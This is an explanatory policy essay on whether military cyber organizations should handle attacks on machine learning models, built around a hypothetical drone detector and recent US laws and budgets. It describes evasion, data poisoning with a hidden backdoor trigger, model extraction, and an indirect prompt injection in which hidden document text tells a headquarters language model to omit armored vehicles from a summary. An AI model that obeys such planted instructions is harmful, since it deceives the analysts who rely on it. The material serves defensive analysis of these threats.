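# Should Military Cybersecurity Organizations Be Responsible for Attacks on Machine Learning Models?

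## What would it mean to put attacks on AI models under military cyber organizations?

A machine learning model is a computer program that gets its behavior from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Armed forces use such models to find vehicles in aerial pictures, sort reports and plan supplies, so their enemies have good reason to make the models fail. Adversarial machine learning is the study and practice of attacking and defending these models. Many of the attacks don't require breaking into a computer system. An attacker can make a model give a wrong answer by changing what its camera picks up or the examples its makers train it on.

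Armed forces have cyber organizations that set cybersecurity policy, defend networks, run cyber red teams (which simulate attacks on networks and software under agreed rules) and authorize systems to run. One proposal is to make these organizations responsible for attacks on models as well. Its critics prefer separate offices for AI assurance, the work of showing with evidence that an AI system performs as needed, including under attack. Some would add AI red teams, which simulate attacks on AI models or systems built on them. The public record on the question is fullest for the United States.

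### Five attacks on one drone

Suppose a reconnaissance drone carries a camera and a vehicle detector. The detector is a model that draws a box around anything in each frame that it classes as a vehicle and adds a label such as "tank" or "truck". A contractor built it by further training another company's published model on a large collection of labeled photographs. An operator on the ground watches the boxes, and a language model at headquarters summarizes the day's detections and other reports.

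This drone is invented, but people have worried about systems like it for some time. RAND researchers Waltzman and Szayna (2019) opened *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning* with a story about a US tank brigade whose drone scouts fed a computer vision system. The enemy tricked the system into classifying grenade flashes as cannon fire, and the brigade shot at its own side and lost six soldiers. The researchers based the story on a real event, in which the tanks had no such vision system.

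The standard vocabulary for these attacks comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards. Its current taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes the field as the study of attacks that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of machine learning systems. It sorts attacks by the stage at which the attacker strikes and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Hamin and co-authors (2026) have since drafted a successor under the same title, and NIST is taking comments on it until December 18, 2026. According to NIST (2026), the draft concentrates on attacks against agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools. It also replaces "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence, following a presidential order of September 2026 that Giella (2026) describes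 in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

In an evasion attack, the enemy alters an input so that a trained model misreads it. A crew paints a pattern on the roof of a truck, and the detector labels the truck a civilian car or draws no box at all. One classic way to find such a pattern is to treat it as an optimization problem. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for the original image and $t$ for the label that the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that produces it:

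$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta)=t$$

An attacker with full access to the model can compute how each pixel affects the output and change the image accordingly. Vassilev and colleagues describe two methods for attackers without that access. One is to query the model and use its outputs to adjust the image, which typically takes fewer than 1,000 queries with recent techniques. The other is to build the pattern against a substitute model and try it on the real one, since patterns that fool one model tend to fool others. Painting a pattern on an object is harder than changing pixels in an image, because the pattern has to survive changes in distance, angle and light, but researchers have fooled road-sign classifiers with black and white stickers.

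Real attackers often use cruder methods than this. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimization. The military equivalent might be covering the truck with a tarpaulin, and it is not obvious that this should count as an attack on a machine learning model.

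Data poisoning corrupts a model's training data so that the model makes errors or carries a hidden trigger, called a backdoor. Suppose someone slips doctored photographs into the contractor's collection, each showing a tank with a small orange square on its hull and the label "truck". The detector learns the association. It behaves normally in any test without the square, but labels a tank a truck whenever the enemy paints the square on it. Researchers first did this to image classifiers in 2017. A backdoor attack requires access to the training data and later control over what the camera sees, and Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning in general difficult to carry out in the real world. The cases they document (a chatbot, a spam filter, a malware classification service) all involved systems that kept updating on whatever data they received. A detector retrained every week on new footage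 from the front would be similarly exposed.

An attacker needs only the ability to query a model to extract it. If the contractor also sells the detector as an online service, a front company for the enemy can subscribe, submit thousands of vehicle pictures and train a copy on the answers. The copy will not match the original exactly, but if it performs about as well, the enemy can use it to test paint schemes. Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers often extract a model to launch a stronger attack afterwards.

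Prompt injection is a threat to the language model at headquarters. An attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them. This works because the model receives instructions and reading material through the same channel. For example, the enemy might leave behind a laptop holding a document with instructions in white type for any AI system to omit armored vehicles near the bridge. If an analyst gives the model that document along with others to summarize, the summary leaves out the vehicles. This is indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants the instructions. In the direct form, the attacker is the person using the model.

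The contractor started from a published model, so the enemy can also alter the drone by tampering with the model file before the contractor downloads it. The file may contain malicious code that runs when a computer opens it. This is ordinary malware, and vulnerability scanners can catch some of it. But the numbers that make up the model may themselves encode a backdoor. Researchers have shown that such backdoors can persist through a customer's further training, and Vassilev and colleagues say that finding them takes new methods.

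### Intrusion and learned behavior

An ordinary intrusion exploits a flaw in code, configuration or credential handling. Someone steals the password to the drone's ground station, or discovers that the radio link accepts commands from any sender. Waltzman and Szayna cite the classical definition of a breach, in which the attacker gains unauthorized access by bypassing a security mechanism. Under that definition, the defender has a fairly clear task, because finding and fixing the flaw stops the attack that used it. Vassilev and colleagues leave such attacks on AI platforms to the traditional cybersecurity taxonomies.

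A model-level attack exploits learned behavior. The truck with the painted roof doesn't gain access to any system, and the detector runs as built. In Waltzman and Szayna's example, a vision system mistook a revolver for a mousetrap after a simple rotation. That error has no faulty line of code to correct. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop of security specialists, lawyers and officials, traces such weaknesses to the interaction between training data and training algorithm. A "patch" may mean retraining the model at considerable expense, it may make the model worse on ordinary inputs, and sometimes it isn't feasible. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, extending the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, that supports securing AI systems through continuous monitoring and updating.

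### The five functions in "responsible"

Proposals to make someone responsible for all this tend to treat it as one job. It is at least five, and "placement" here means the assignment of any of the five to an organization. For the drone they come out as follows:

- Policy: someone writes the rule that a vehicle detector must face attack tests before a unit flies with it.
- Test methods: someone decides which attacks those tests include, how much the imagined enemy knows about the detector, and what result counts as good enough.
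- Testing: someone prints the patterns, lays them on trucks, flies the drone over them and writes down what happened.
- Authorization: a named official reads the results and lets the drone into service or keeps it out.
- Incident response: crews report that the detector keeps missing trucks in one valley, and someone has to find out why, pull the model if necessary and warn the other units that use it.

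Assigning each of the five functions to one of two candidate organizations allows 32 arrangements, and "give it to cyber", taken literally, describes only the one where the cyber organization does all five. The functions also depend on each other. An official who authorizes the drone without attack tests is guessing how it will perform under attack, and a program manager can ignore a tester's reports if the tester doesn't have direct contact with that official. Incident response looks like the most natural fit for people who already handle network incidents, but they may have to trace those missed trucks to a batch of photographs from two years earlier. Tracing a failure to the training samples that produced it is a separate technique, which Vassilev and colleagues list as poison forensics.

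Different bodies can hold different functions, and some already do. NIST supplies terms and describes test methods for the whole country, but its guidance on adversarial machine learning is voluntary and, as Vassilev and colleagues state, lacks the force of law, and NIST has no power to ground a drone. In the scheme that Waltzman and Szayna proposed, computer emergency response teams would handle vulnerabilities and incidents, a NIST standards body would bring government, industry and universities together on standards, and research would continue at places such as the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. Musser and colleagues urge governments to go beyond writing standards and to provide test beds or enable audits, which implies that a government can write standards yet neglect testing.

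A military can also make AI security policy part of its cybersecurity policy without deciding who does the testing. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, organizes guidelines on the cybersecurity risks of AI systems under the outcomes of NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework. An armed force could adopt those guidelines in full and still have an AI test office test the detector. In the United States, law and departmental policy have already assigned some of the five functions, which narrows the practical options there.

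### The pragmatic argument

Advocates of cyber organizations tend to make their case in pieces. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Defending models against attack takes money, staff, legal authority and a checkpoint that programs cannot skip.
2. Cyber organizations have these things, and AI test offices largely do not.
3. Building them anew would take years, and armed forces are fielding models now.
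4. The methods peculiar to machine learning can survive inside a cyber organization.

The conclusion is that militaries should make their cyber organizations responsible for attacks on models. The checkpoint in premise 1 is the authorization to operate, a named official's formal decision to accept a system's cybersecurity risk and let it run. The argument also depends on an unstated value judgment that a tolerable defense soon is worth more than a better one later. Someone who expects few attacks on models in the next several years could accept all four premises and still prefer to wait and build a specialist office.

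Waltzman and Szayna gave an early version of the case. They wanted existing emergency response teams strengthened and extended to cover machine learning. They credited the US Department of Defense with good first steps, but warned it not to repeat the mistake of treating security as an afterthought. They faulted one of its teams, set up in April 2017 to bring machine learning into the analysis of military data, because it had no explicit mandate to find ways to detect and counter attempts to deceive the technology. Their version is narrower than the four premises because it relies on the emergency response teams' experience and worldwide network and does not use a checkpoint.

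The history Waltzman and Szayna tell partly supports and partly undercuts premise 3, the claim about time. The Morris Worm, one of the first computer viruses to do serious damage on the internet, struck in November 1988, and the first emergency response center opened at Carnegie Mellon University within weeks, so founding an office can be quick. The network and habits of cooperation took decades. A year after the Morris Worm, another worm exposed how badly the new teams coordinated, which led to an international forum for them in 1990, and by 2019 that forum had more than 400 members. Waltzman and Szayna also quote a Navy review of March 2019 that found the United States "relatively flat-footed" against Chinese and Russian hackers. That finding is awkward for a case for giving cyber organizations more to do, because it shows that an organization can have a budget and legal powers and still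 be losing at its present task.

The argument is pragmatic because none of its premises requires an attack on a model to be a kind of hacking. One could instead argue from definitions that models are software, that attacks on software are cyberattacks, and that cyber organizations should therefore deal with them. The painted truck is a problem for that argument, since nobody has gained access to anything, but not for the pragmatic one. Phishing works by deceiving a person and requires no flaw in the code, yet cybersecurity staff deal with it because they have the mail filters, the training budget and the telephone number to call. To answer the pragmatic argument, a critic has to show both that model attacks differ in kind from intrusions and that the difference will make a cyber organization do the work badly.

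The argument also depends on facts that can change. If a legislature gave an AI test office its own budget and a veto over fielding, premise 2 would be false in that country, whatever the nature of the attacks.

Premise 4 is the most disputed of the four. In its favor, the two fields share a lot of vocabulary. Cybersecurity specialists usually sort attacks by whether they damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Vassilev and colleagues use nearly the same categories, but they replace confidentiality with "privacy" and add a fourth category, for generative models, that covers getting around restrictions on misuse. According to a summary from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Andrew Lohn's primer *Hacking AI* divides threats to military models along the same lines. Some practices also seem to transfer. Waltzman and Szayna name red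 teaming and confidential reporting of vulnerabilities, and most participants in a workshop described by Musser and colleagues wanted practitioners to experiment with extending existing cybersecurity processes to AI.

Much of the case against comes from the same sources. Waltzman and Szayna concede that attacks that deceive a model from outside would be "beyond the experience" of the response teams' staff, who would need colleagues with new kinds of expertise. Musser and colleagues observe that a weakness may disappear when the model is next retrained, or exist only in the version on one device, and that specialists often cannot agree on what counts as a vulnerability. Sunglasses, for example, make face recognition harder, but people wear them to block the sun. A process that numbers each flaw and tracks it until someone fixes it will handle such cases awkwardly, so extending it may mean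 keeping the forms but replacing most of what goes into them.

According to Vassilev and colleagues, the field has a history of defenses that passed weak tests and then failed against stronger attacks. They cite one group of researchers who got past 13 published defenses with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense. Designing these attacks takes skill and has to be done again for each new defense. An assessor with a fixed list of known attacks could run every test correctly and still approve a detector that a competent enemy would fool.

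Of the five functions, this dispute matters most for test methods and testing. It matters much less for authorization, where the official needs an informative test result and the power to refuse, but need not be able to produce the result. On the drone, a cyber assessor can confirm that the ground station's passwords are strong, that the radio link uses encryption and that the model file matches the one the contractor shipped. These checks are useful, but the painted truck would still get past the detector. Premise 4 holds only if someone in the same organization also has the time, skill and orders to paint trucks and test the detector against them.

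## Who is responsible for attacks on AI models in the US military now?

No single office in the US military is responsible for attacks on AI models, but since December 2025 Congress and the White House have given cyber organizations much of the work. Congress ordered the Pentagon to write a cybersecurity policy for AI. President Trump then ordered the Pentagon to produce standard test methods for AI through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive systems. Neither order mentions evasion or assigns responsibility for field tests, such as painting trucks and flying drones over them.

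### The offices

The Pentagon's Chief Information Officer (CIO) sets cybersecurity policy for the whole department, and authorizing officials apply it when they decide whether a system may run. US Cyber Command conducts military operations in computer networks. A command under it, the Department of Defense Cyber Defense Command, defends the Pentagon's networks. If someone entered the drone's ground station with a stolen password, these organizations would deal with it.

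The NSA also belongs to the Pentagon, and the same general has traditionally led it and Cyber Command. The NSA's director is the "National Manager" for national security systems, a legal category that includes systems used for intelligence, for commanding forces and in weapons. The drone would almost certainly count. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), dated June 12, the director assesses the security of these systems across the government, runs a technical center that evaluates and certifies them, and can send an agency an emergency directive about a system under threat.

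The Committee on National Security Systems sets standing rules for the same systems. A National Security Council staff member chairs it, and its four members are the Pentagon's CIO, the intelligence agencies' CIO, the federal CIO and the NSA director's deputy for this work. No chief AI officer has a seat. In Memorandum 12, the White House also gave the committee 90 days to decide which of the NSA's standing directives to keep and reissue as its own. The NSA keeps its emergency powers, but its standing directives are moving to the committee, where it has one of four seats.

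Three other bodies have a role, though none is primarily a cyber organization. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (the chief AI office) promotes and supplies AI across the department, and its head leads a team that Congress created to write an assessment framework for models. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether major systems work under realistic combat conditions. Cyber red teams support those tests, and according to *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), the secretary may not eliminate some of these teams without a certification to Congress. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds research on new attacks and defenses but has no say over which of them the services must use.

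The table matches the five functions to these offices. Its right-hand column covers only what Congress and the White House have ordered for AI since December 2025.

| Function | Ordinary cybersecurity | Attacks on AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | CIO; Committee on National Security Systems | Secretary of War; the same committee, with the White House budget office |
| Test methods | NIST baselines, with additions from the committee and the NSA | NSA director and Director of National Intelligence; the chief AI office's assessment team |
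| Testing | Cyber red teams; operational test office | No single office |
| Authorization | Authorizing officials, under CIO policy | No new assignment, so the same officials |
| Incident response | Cyber Defense Command; NSA director in emergencies | No office named |

### Section 1512 of the fiscal 2026 act

Congress passes a defense authorization act for each fiscal year, and the one for 2026 became law on December 18, 2025. The U.S. Congress, in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide policy for the "cybersecurity and associated governance" of AI systems and the models in them. (Trump's orders call the same person the Secretary of War.) The policy has to cover the following:

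- protection against security threats specific to AI
- cybersecurity measures throughout a system's life
- the use of frameworks that industry recognizes
- standards for governance, testing, auditing and monitoring
- training, so that staff can identify and reduce weaknesses specific to AI

For the threats, Congress wrote "including" and then named seven:

- model serialization attacks, which hide malicious code in a saved model file
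- model tampering
- data leakage
- adversarial prompt injection
- model extraction
- model jailbreaks, which get a model past its built-in restrictions
- supply chain attacks, which compromise something the builder takes from somebody else

Congress's list covers three of the five kinds of attack the enemy could use in the drone example. It names prompt injection and extraction, and three other entries cover tampering with the contractor's model file. It does not name evasion or data poisoning, the enemy's two ways of hiding a tank from the detector itself, so the list is better suited to language models used in offices than to drone cameras.

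The omission may not matter much legally. The word "including" leaves the list open, so the secretary can add to it. Congress also asked for testing standards that protect systems "against corruption and unauthorized manipulation". Doctored training photographs are a fairly clear case of corruption, and they are also a supply chain attack if they came from an outside supplier. The painted truck fits less well, because its crew doesn't need authorization to paint it and never touches the detector. A policy writer who wanted to cover this attack could argue that the crew manipulated the system through its camera. But anyone who checks a program's compliance will probably start with the seven named threats and may not look further.

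Some summaries make section 1512 look broader than it is. The Congressional Research Service lists data poisoning, counterfeit parts and unauthorized access among the risks that the section 1512 policy must address, but the section names none of them. The Service also describes the policy as an extension of existing cybersecurity frameworks, which section 1512 does not require. This difference matters because a legal duty to extend those frameworks would come close to making cybersecurity organizations responsible by law for attacks on AI models. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), a summary from an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, puts data poisoning in section 1513, the neighboring provision on security requirements for AI procurement. The Congressional Research Service may have combined the two sections.

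The section does not name a responsible office either. It assigns the policy to the secretary, who could delegate it to the CIO, the chief AI office or both. Congress put the policy on model security with the act's cybersecurity provisions, and it put the assessment team that the chief AI office leads with the AI provisions. This placement suggests that the CIO is the natural choice to write the policy, though the law would permit another office to write it.

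Congress also asked for a review of the department's existing practice, with a report due to the House and Senate Armed Services Committees by August 31, 2026. The report must identify gaps in defenses against threats specific to AI, and assess the risks from AI software that staff use with or without permission, including models from foreign countries of concern. It must also state any further authorities, resources or legislation the department needs to carry out the policy. Congress therefore did not take for granted the second premise of the pragmatic argument, that cyber organizations already have the money and the powers.

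### Memorandum 11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, is mostly about getting AI into military and intelligence use faster. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum, and four of its orders bear on attacks on models:

- The Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office were to issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems by September 3, 2026.
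- The Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA director were to write a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance by October 3, with guidance that sets baseline AI security practices.
- The Secretary of War, "through the NSA Director", and the Director of National Intelligence were to submit standard methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI, also by October 3.
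- The same three officials and the Secretary of Energy were to form partnerships with willing AI companies by that date, working through the NSA's AI Security Center. The partnerships are meant to protect advanced models against threats that include "malicious distillation", a form of model extraction. They may include joint AI red-team exercises.

All of these dates, like those in section 1512, are deadlines, and outsiders may have trouble telling whether the Pentagon met them. Congress did not require the Pentagon to publish the section 1512 policy, and the August report goes to the two committees. The test methods go to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director for review, at whatever classification level is appropriate, and are to be published only "where appropriate".

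The White House defines AI security as protecting the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of AI systems. In cybersecurity, these terms mean keeping secrets from outsiders, preventing improper changes, and keeping the system working when people need it. Robustness is defined separately, as the ability to "maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including circumstances the designers did not intend.

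In the painted truck example, no secret has leaked, nobody has altered the detector or its data, and the detector is running. On a narrow reading, AI security is intact and robustness has failed. On a wider reading, integrity includes the correctness of the model's output. Vassilev and colleagues use the wider reading in NIST's taxonomy, which classifies evasion as an attack on integrity. The memorandum does not specify which reading applies, so the people who write the baseline practices can decide. If they choose the narrow one, a contractor could meet the baseline by locking down its servers and verifying the model file, without ever testing the detector on a painted truck.

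The order on test methods is broader, since it isn't limited to AI security. Methods for checking robustness would fit it well, because elsewhere in the memorandum Trump requires that all AI in national security use be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". But the passage on test methods says testing must assure confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability, and doesn't list robustness. The only instruction specifically about robustness is for agencies to prioritize research on it, if Congress provides the money.

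Incident response has a similar gap. The White House memorandum defines "AI incident response" broadly, as dealing with any accidental or deliberate loss of performance or data, and specifically mentions adversarial attacks. This would cover a detector that keeps missing trucks in one valley. But the term appears only in the list of definitions, and the memorandum doesn't order anyone to do the work.

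### How much of the cyber placement is already in force

Policy has moved further toward cybersecurity organizations than any other function. A cybersecurity committee and the budget office share the job of writing AI policy for national security systems, and section 1512 treats model security as part of cybersecurity. Having an AI assurance office set these rules would now mean taking the job from an organization that already has it.

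The White House's decision to assign test methods to the NSA director is more surprising, because critics of the cyber placement worry most about this function and the NSA mainly works on codes, interception and network security. A defender of the decision could point to the AI Security Center, since a specialist AI unit inside a cyber organization is what premise 4 of the pragmatic argument requires. But the memorandum assigns the test methods to the director without mentioning the center, which it names only for the work with companies. The director decides whether the center's specialists write the methods.

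The NSA shares the order with the Director of National Intelligence, and Congress has given the chief AI office's team its own mandate to write testing procedures. The memorandum does not remove that mandate, because a memorandum cannot repeal a statute and this one expressly preserves powers granted by law. The contractor who built the drone's detector could therefore face two sets of test methods from two parts of the same department, and neither the memorandum nor section 1512 has a rule for which set takes precedence.

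NIST's guidance is voluntary, but a NIST standard on testing models against attack could also bind the Pentagon without a new law. In Memorandum 12, the White House made NIST's cybersecurity standards the minimum for national security systems unless the committee decides otherwise. NIST's existing taxonomy would not bind the Pentagon in this way because it sets no threshold that a detector could pass or fail.

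Testing itself remains largely unassigned. Section 1512 requires standards for it and Memorandum 11 requires methods, but someone still has to run the tests, which can mean spending a week on a range with a drone and paint. The closest thing to a dedicated place for this work is a planned AI test range. Trump asked officials to include it in a roadmap for computing resources, and it depends on money from Congress. In practice, the work falls to whichever program office, contractor or test organization takes it up.

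Cybersecurity organizations were already responsible for authorization, and neither order changes that or requires an authorizing official to see attack test results before signing. The section 1512 policy could add that requirement, which would probably do more to protect the drone than anything else the policy might contain.

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, agency leaders and commanders are accountable for the outcome under Memorandum 11. A commander whose drone misses a column of tanks will have to answer for it, even if the NSA chose the tests and the CIO's officials approved the drone for use.

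Military cyber organizations are partly responsible for handling attacks on AI models. They are in charge of most of the policy, a large share of the test methods and the existing checkpoint. But nobody has told them to run the tests, or to find out why a fielded model has started to fail.

### The House bill for fiscal 2027

Handing the problem to "cyber" also assumes that the Pentagon has a clear chain of responsibility for cybersecurity, which the House Armed Services Committee doubts. Section 1502 of the committee's May 2026 draft of *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would require the secretary to review who does what in cybersecurity, information technology and network defense, and to name one official as solely accountable for the cybersecurity of the department's information networks. The review would cover the CIO, the Assistant Secretary for Cyber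 Policy, the Principal Cyber Advisor, the head of Cyber Command, the Cyber Defense Command and any other offices the secretary adds.

The secretary would have to brief Congress within 45 days of enactment and submit a report within 90 days showing each reviewed office's responsibilities before and after the changes. All the changes would have to be in place within a year. The secretary could merge offices and move staff between them, but could not alter any role that another law expressly requires.

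The section would also bar the secretary from creating a new office to carry out the review's goals unless the office was necessary to achieve them. This would not forbid a separate AI assurance or red-team office, because the limit applies only to the reorganization of cybersecurity. But it would be harder to argue for a new office while the Pentagon was under orders to remove overlapping ones.

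Section 1502 has both benefits and drawbacks for the pragmatic argument. A single accountable official would be the obvious person to put in charge of model security, which would settle which cyber organization should handle it. But the draft makes that official accountable for "information networks", and a vehicle detector on a drone is not obviously part of one. The section does not mention AI. A reorganized cyber leadership might spend its first year on the merger and treat attacks on models as someone else's responsibility.

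The bill has moved slowly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the House passed an amended version by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, 2026, and arranged to send it to the Senate with an unrelated bill on voter eligibility attached. A vote to move ahead with the Senate's own version had failed eight days earlier. The bill was still before Congress on October 6, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to both Armed Services Committees. POGO (2026), a watchdog group, has since described the bill as "almost done". Section 1502 may have changed, since the House allowed votes on 320 amendments.

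Another part of the May draft would instead have the chief AI office organize the attack tests. The House Armed Services Committee would have that office set up a framework for evaluating, authorizing and deploying new AI systems, with the aim of getting them into use within 30 days of their public release. The framework would include adversarial testing. The cyber side would keep a role in authorization, since the chief AI office would work with the CIO to speed it up. The framework would apply only to platforms that serve many parts of the department, which might well include the language model at headquarters. It would not cover the drone's detector, which was built for a single system.

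## Would cyber organizations bring money and people?

Premise 2 of the pragmatic argument is that cyber organizations already have what they need to defend models, including money and staff. For fiscal 2026, the Pentagon asked Congress for about $15.1 billion for cyberspace activities, 4.1% more than the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request* (2025). For fiscal 2027, it asked for nearly $20.5 billion, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet.

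| Part of the request | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | $9.1 billion | $12.1 billion | +33% |
| Cyberspace operations | $5.4 billion | $7.7 billion | +43% |
| Research and development | $612 million | $633 million | +3% |
| Total | $15.1 billion | $20.5 billion | +36% |

Funding for research and development, the obvious source of money for work on new attacks and defenses, barely grew, and its share of the total fell from about 4% to about 3%.

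No single organization controls this money. The total combines requests from the services, Cyber Command and several defense agencies, across separate accounts for operations, procurement and research. Cyber Command's share of the 2026 request was about $2.6 billion. The total also varies by source. MeriTalk's *From Golden Dome to Drones* gives a 2027 figure of $11.3 billion for "cyber-related" activities, a little over half of the $20.5 billion.

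In August 2026 Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber advisor, said that AI for the Army's cyber work now needed dedicated funding because Army Cyber Command cannot pay for AI from its operating budget alone (Breaking Defense, *Army cyber defenses need 'dedicated funding' for AI, top official says*, 2026). Because the money is divided into accounts, a commander in that position could agree that somebody should test the drone's detector and still have no account to pay for the test.

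### Spending on attacks against models

No public total seems to exist for AI assurance, or for research into attacks on models, to compare with these sums. The Congressional Research Service notes that the cyber budget may include AI programs even when they lack the "cyber" label, and that it includes classified programs, whose details the Pentagon has usually sent to Congress in a classified annex. The $15.1 billion therefore probably already includes some spending on attacks against models, but an outsider cannot separate it.

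One small Army budget line did mention testing AI against threats. HigherGov's *Assessments and Evaluations Cyber Vulnerabilities*, a summary of the Army's budget documents, describes a program to find and fix cyber weaknesses in weapon systems. The Army requested $10.1 million for it in fiscal 2025, up from $6.0 million. Much of the increase was for a red team, whose tasks included developing "Threat Counter Artificial Intelligence" to test Army and Pentagon AI against realistic threats. Even the whole $4.1 million increase would have been only about 0.03% of that year's $14.5 billion cyber request.

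Most other spending that combines "AI" and "cyber" is not for protecting machine learning models from attack. Cyber Command's request for AI rises from $5 million to $138 million in fiscal 2027, according to *Massive AI budget hike signals Pentagon shift to more offensive cyber missions*, but the command wants AI to help choose targets, plan missions and sort data. Pugh's three current projects use AI to detect and respond to intruders on Army networks, to deceive attackers, and to audit the security of vendors and of the Army's own network. Another Army research line, summarized in HigherGov's *C3I Cyber Advanced Development*, aims to counter an enemy's use of AI against tactical networks. This spending may be worthwhile, but it would not help the Army find out whether paint on a truck roof can fool a drone.

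In March 2026 the Army asked industry for help with AI assurance, and its researchers named data poisoning and manipulated inputs among their concerns, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army eyes artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning assurance* (2026).

### 240 people and $151 million

Mark Gorak, who oversees resources and analysis in the Pentagon CIO's office, put the department's cyber workforce at about 240,000 in November 2026 and said it was 24,000 people short (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training*). He also said that the department now defines 79 kinds of cybersecurity job, up from 76 a year earlier. His workforce count is broader than that of GAO (2025), the audit agency of Congress, which counted about 61,000 military and civilian staff, plus more than 9,500 contractors, in the organizations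 that conduct cyberspace operations.

As an illustration, which is not anybody's actual proposal, suppose the Pentagon assigned 0.1% of its cyber positions and 1% of its fiscal 2026 cyber request to attacks on models:

$$0.001 \times 240{,}000 = 240 \text{ people}$$

$$0.01 \times \$15.1 \text{ billion} = \$151 \text{ million}$$

If each person cost $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, the staff would cost $60 million, leaving $91 million for computing, test ranges and contractors. The $151 million is about 37 times the increase in the Army budget line. This is the most persuasive form of the pragmatic argument, because a share too small for most of the cyber workforce to notice would pay for a serious testing program.

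The shares would be larger if the money and people came from the places best suited to the work. The $151 million would be a quarter of the research and development budget. The 240 people would still be only about 0.4% of the staff at the organizations that GAO counted.

Moving 240 people would increase the cyber workforce's shortage from 24,000 to 24,240, so the fact that it already lacks a tenth of its people is a weak objection. A more serious objection is that units may not give up people with the right skills. Someone who can design an adaptive attack on a vehicle detector needs to be good at programming and statistics. A network defense unit with vacancies will be reluctant to lose that person, and a manager who has to give up a position may well offer an empty one.

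Automation might free some staff. Katherine Sutton, the Assistant Secretary of War for Cyber Policy, expects AI to take over some of the lower-risk work that cyber staff do now. But in *CYBERCOM Posture* (Sutton, 2026), her written testimony to a House committee, she wants to move those people to specialized skills for cyber operations. Unless somebody assigns part of the freed time to testing models, it will go to other work.

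### Hiring and pay

The Pentagon has a special personnel system for civilian cyber staff, the Cyber Excepted Service, which is exempt from the civil service's usual competitive hiring rules and gives managers more freedom over pay. According to AFCEA's *FY26 NDAA Highlights Cybersecurity*, the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires higher pay for these positions. In March 2026, the Pentagon's CIO, Kirsten Davies, told Congress in *Information Technology Posture of the Department of War* that the act's expansion of the system had added up to 500 positions for hard-to-fill, highly skilled roles and extended eligibility to critical jobs in combatant commands and defense agencies. The 500 positions equal about 2% of the shortage that Gorak reported.

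Machine learning specialists could probably be brought in this way. Davies did not mention them, but she did not limit the positions to network specialists either. She described the roles as "essential for cyber planning and operations", and an agency could fairly easily describe a job testing the headquarters language model for prompt injection that way. A job designing paint schemes for trucks would be harder to fit. Making cyber organizations responsible for attacks on models would help, because the people who carry out those attacks in tests would then count as cyber staff.

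Pay is a harder problem. Davies said the new flexibility would let the department offer salaries comparable to those at other federal agencies. But someone who can break a vision model can also work for an AI company, and Sutton told Congress that the department already struggles to keep its most skilled cyber operators when they have "lucrative private-sector opportunities".

Gorak also wants to hire for demonstrated skill and give less weight to degrees and years of experience. He would test candidates on everything the job requires, under a strict time limit, in a cyber range (a practice network for attack and defense). If the range included a machine learning model to attack, this might suit people who learned to attack models in a university lab but have no security certificates.

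Davies called recruiting enough new people to fill the shortage "simply not an achievable goal" and is planning a program to retrain existing personnel, including in AI skills. Using the cyber workforce to test models would therefore depend largely on training.

### The AI training requirements

Two new requirements add AI to cybersecurity training. Section 1515 of the fiscal 2026 act gives the CIO until December 18, 2026 to revise the mandatory cybersecurity training for members of the armed forces and the department's civilian employees. The revised training must cover the "unique cybersecurity challenges posed by the use of artificial intelligence" (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515*, 2025, in AGORA's database of AI laws). The second requirement, which Gorak announced in November 2026, applies to the cyber workforce and makes AI a fundamental part of training for every cybersecurity role.

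"AI training" could mean teaching people to use AI, to defend networks against attackers who use it, or to test models under attack. Section 1515 is about risks, so it probably covers defense. The "use of artificial intelligence" could be the enemy's, such as writing convincing phishing emails, or the staff's own, such as an analyst giving a language model a document with hidden instructions. Either way, the course is for everyone, whatever their job, and Congress did not ask for anything on testing models.

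Gorak did not specify what the cyber workforce will learn. His remarks on hiring suggest that using AI will be a large part of it, because he wants a time limit so strict that candidates cannot finish without AI. It is reasonable to expect a network defender in 2026 to use AI, but a person can use a language model without learning how to compute an adversarial pattern or what a backdoor looks like. The CIO could add a module on attacking models to either course, since neither requirement rules it out.

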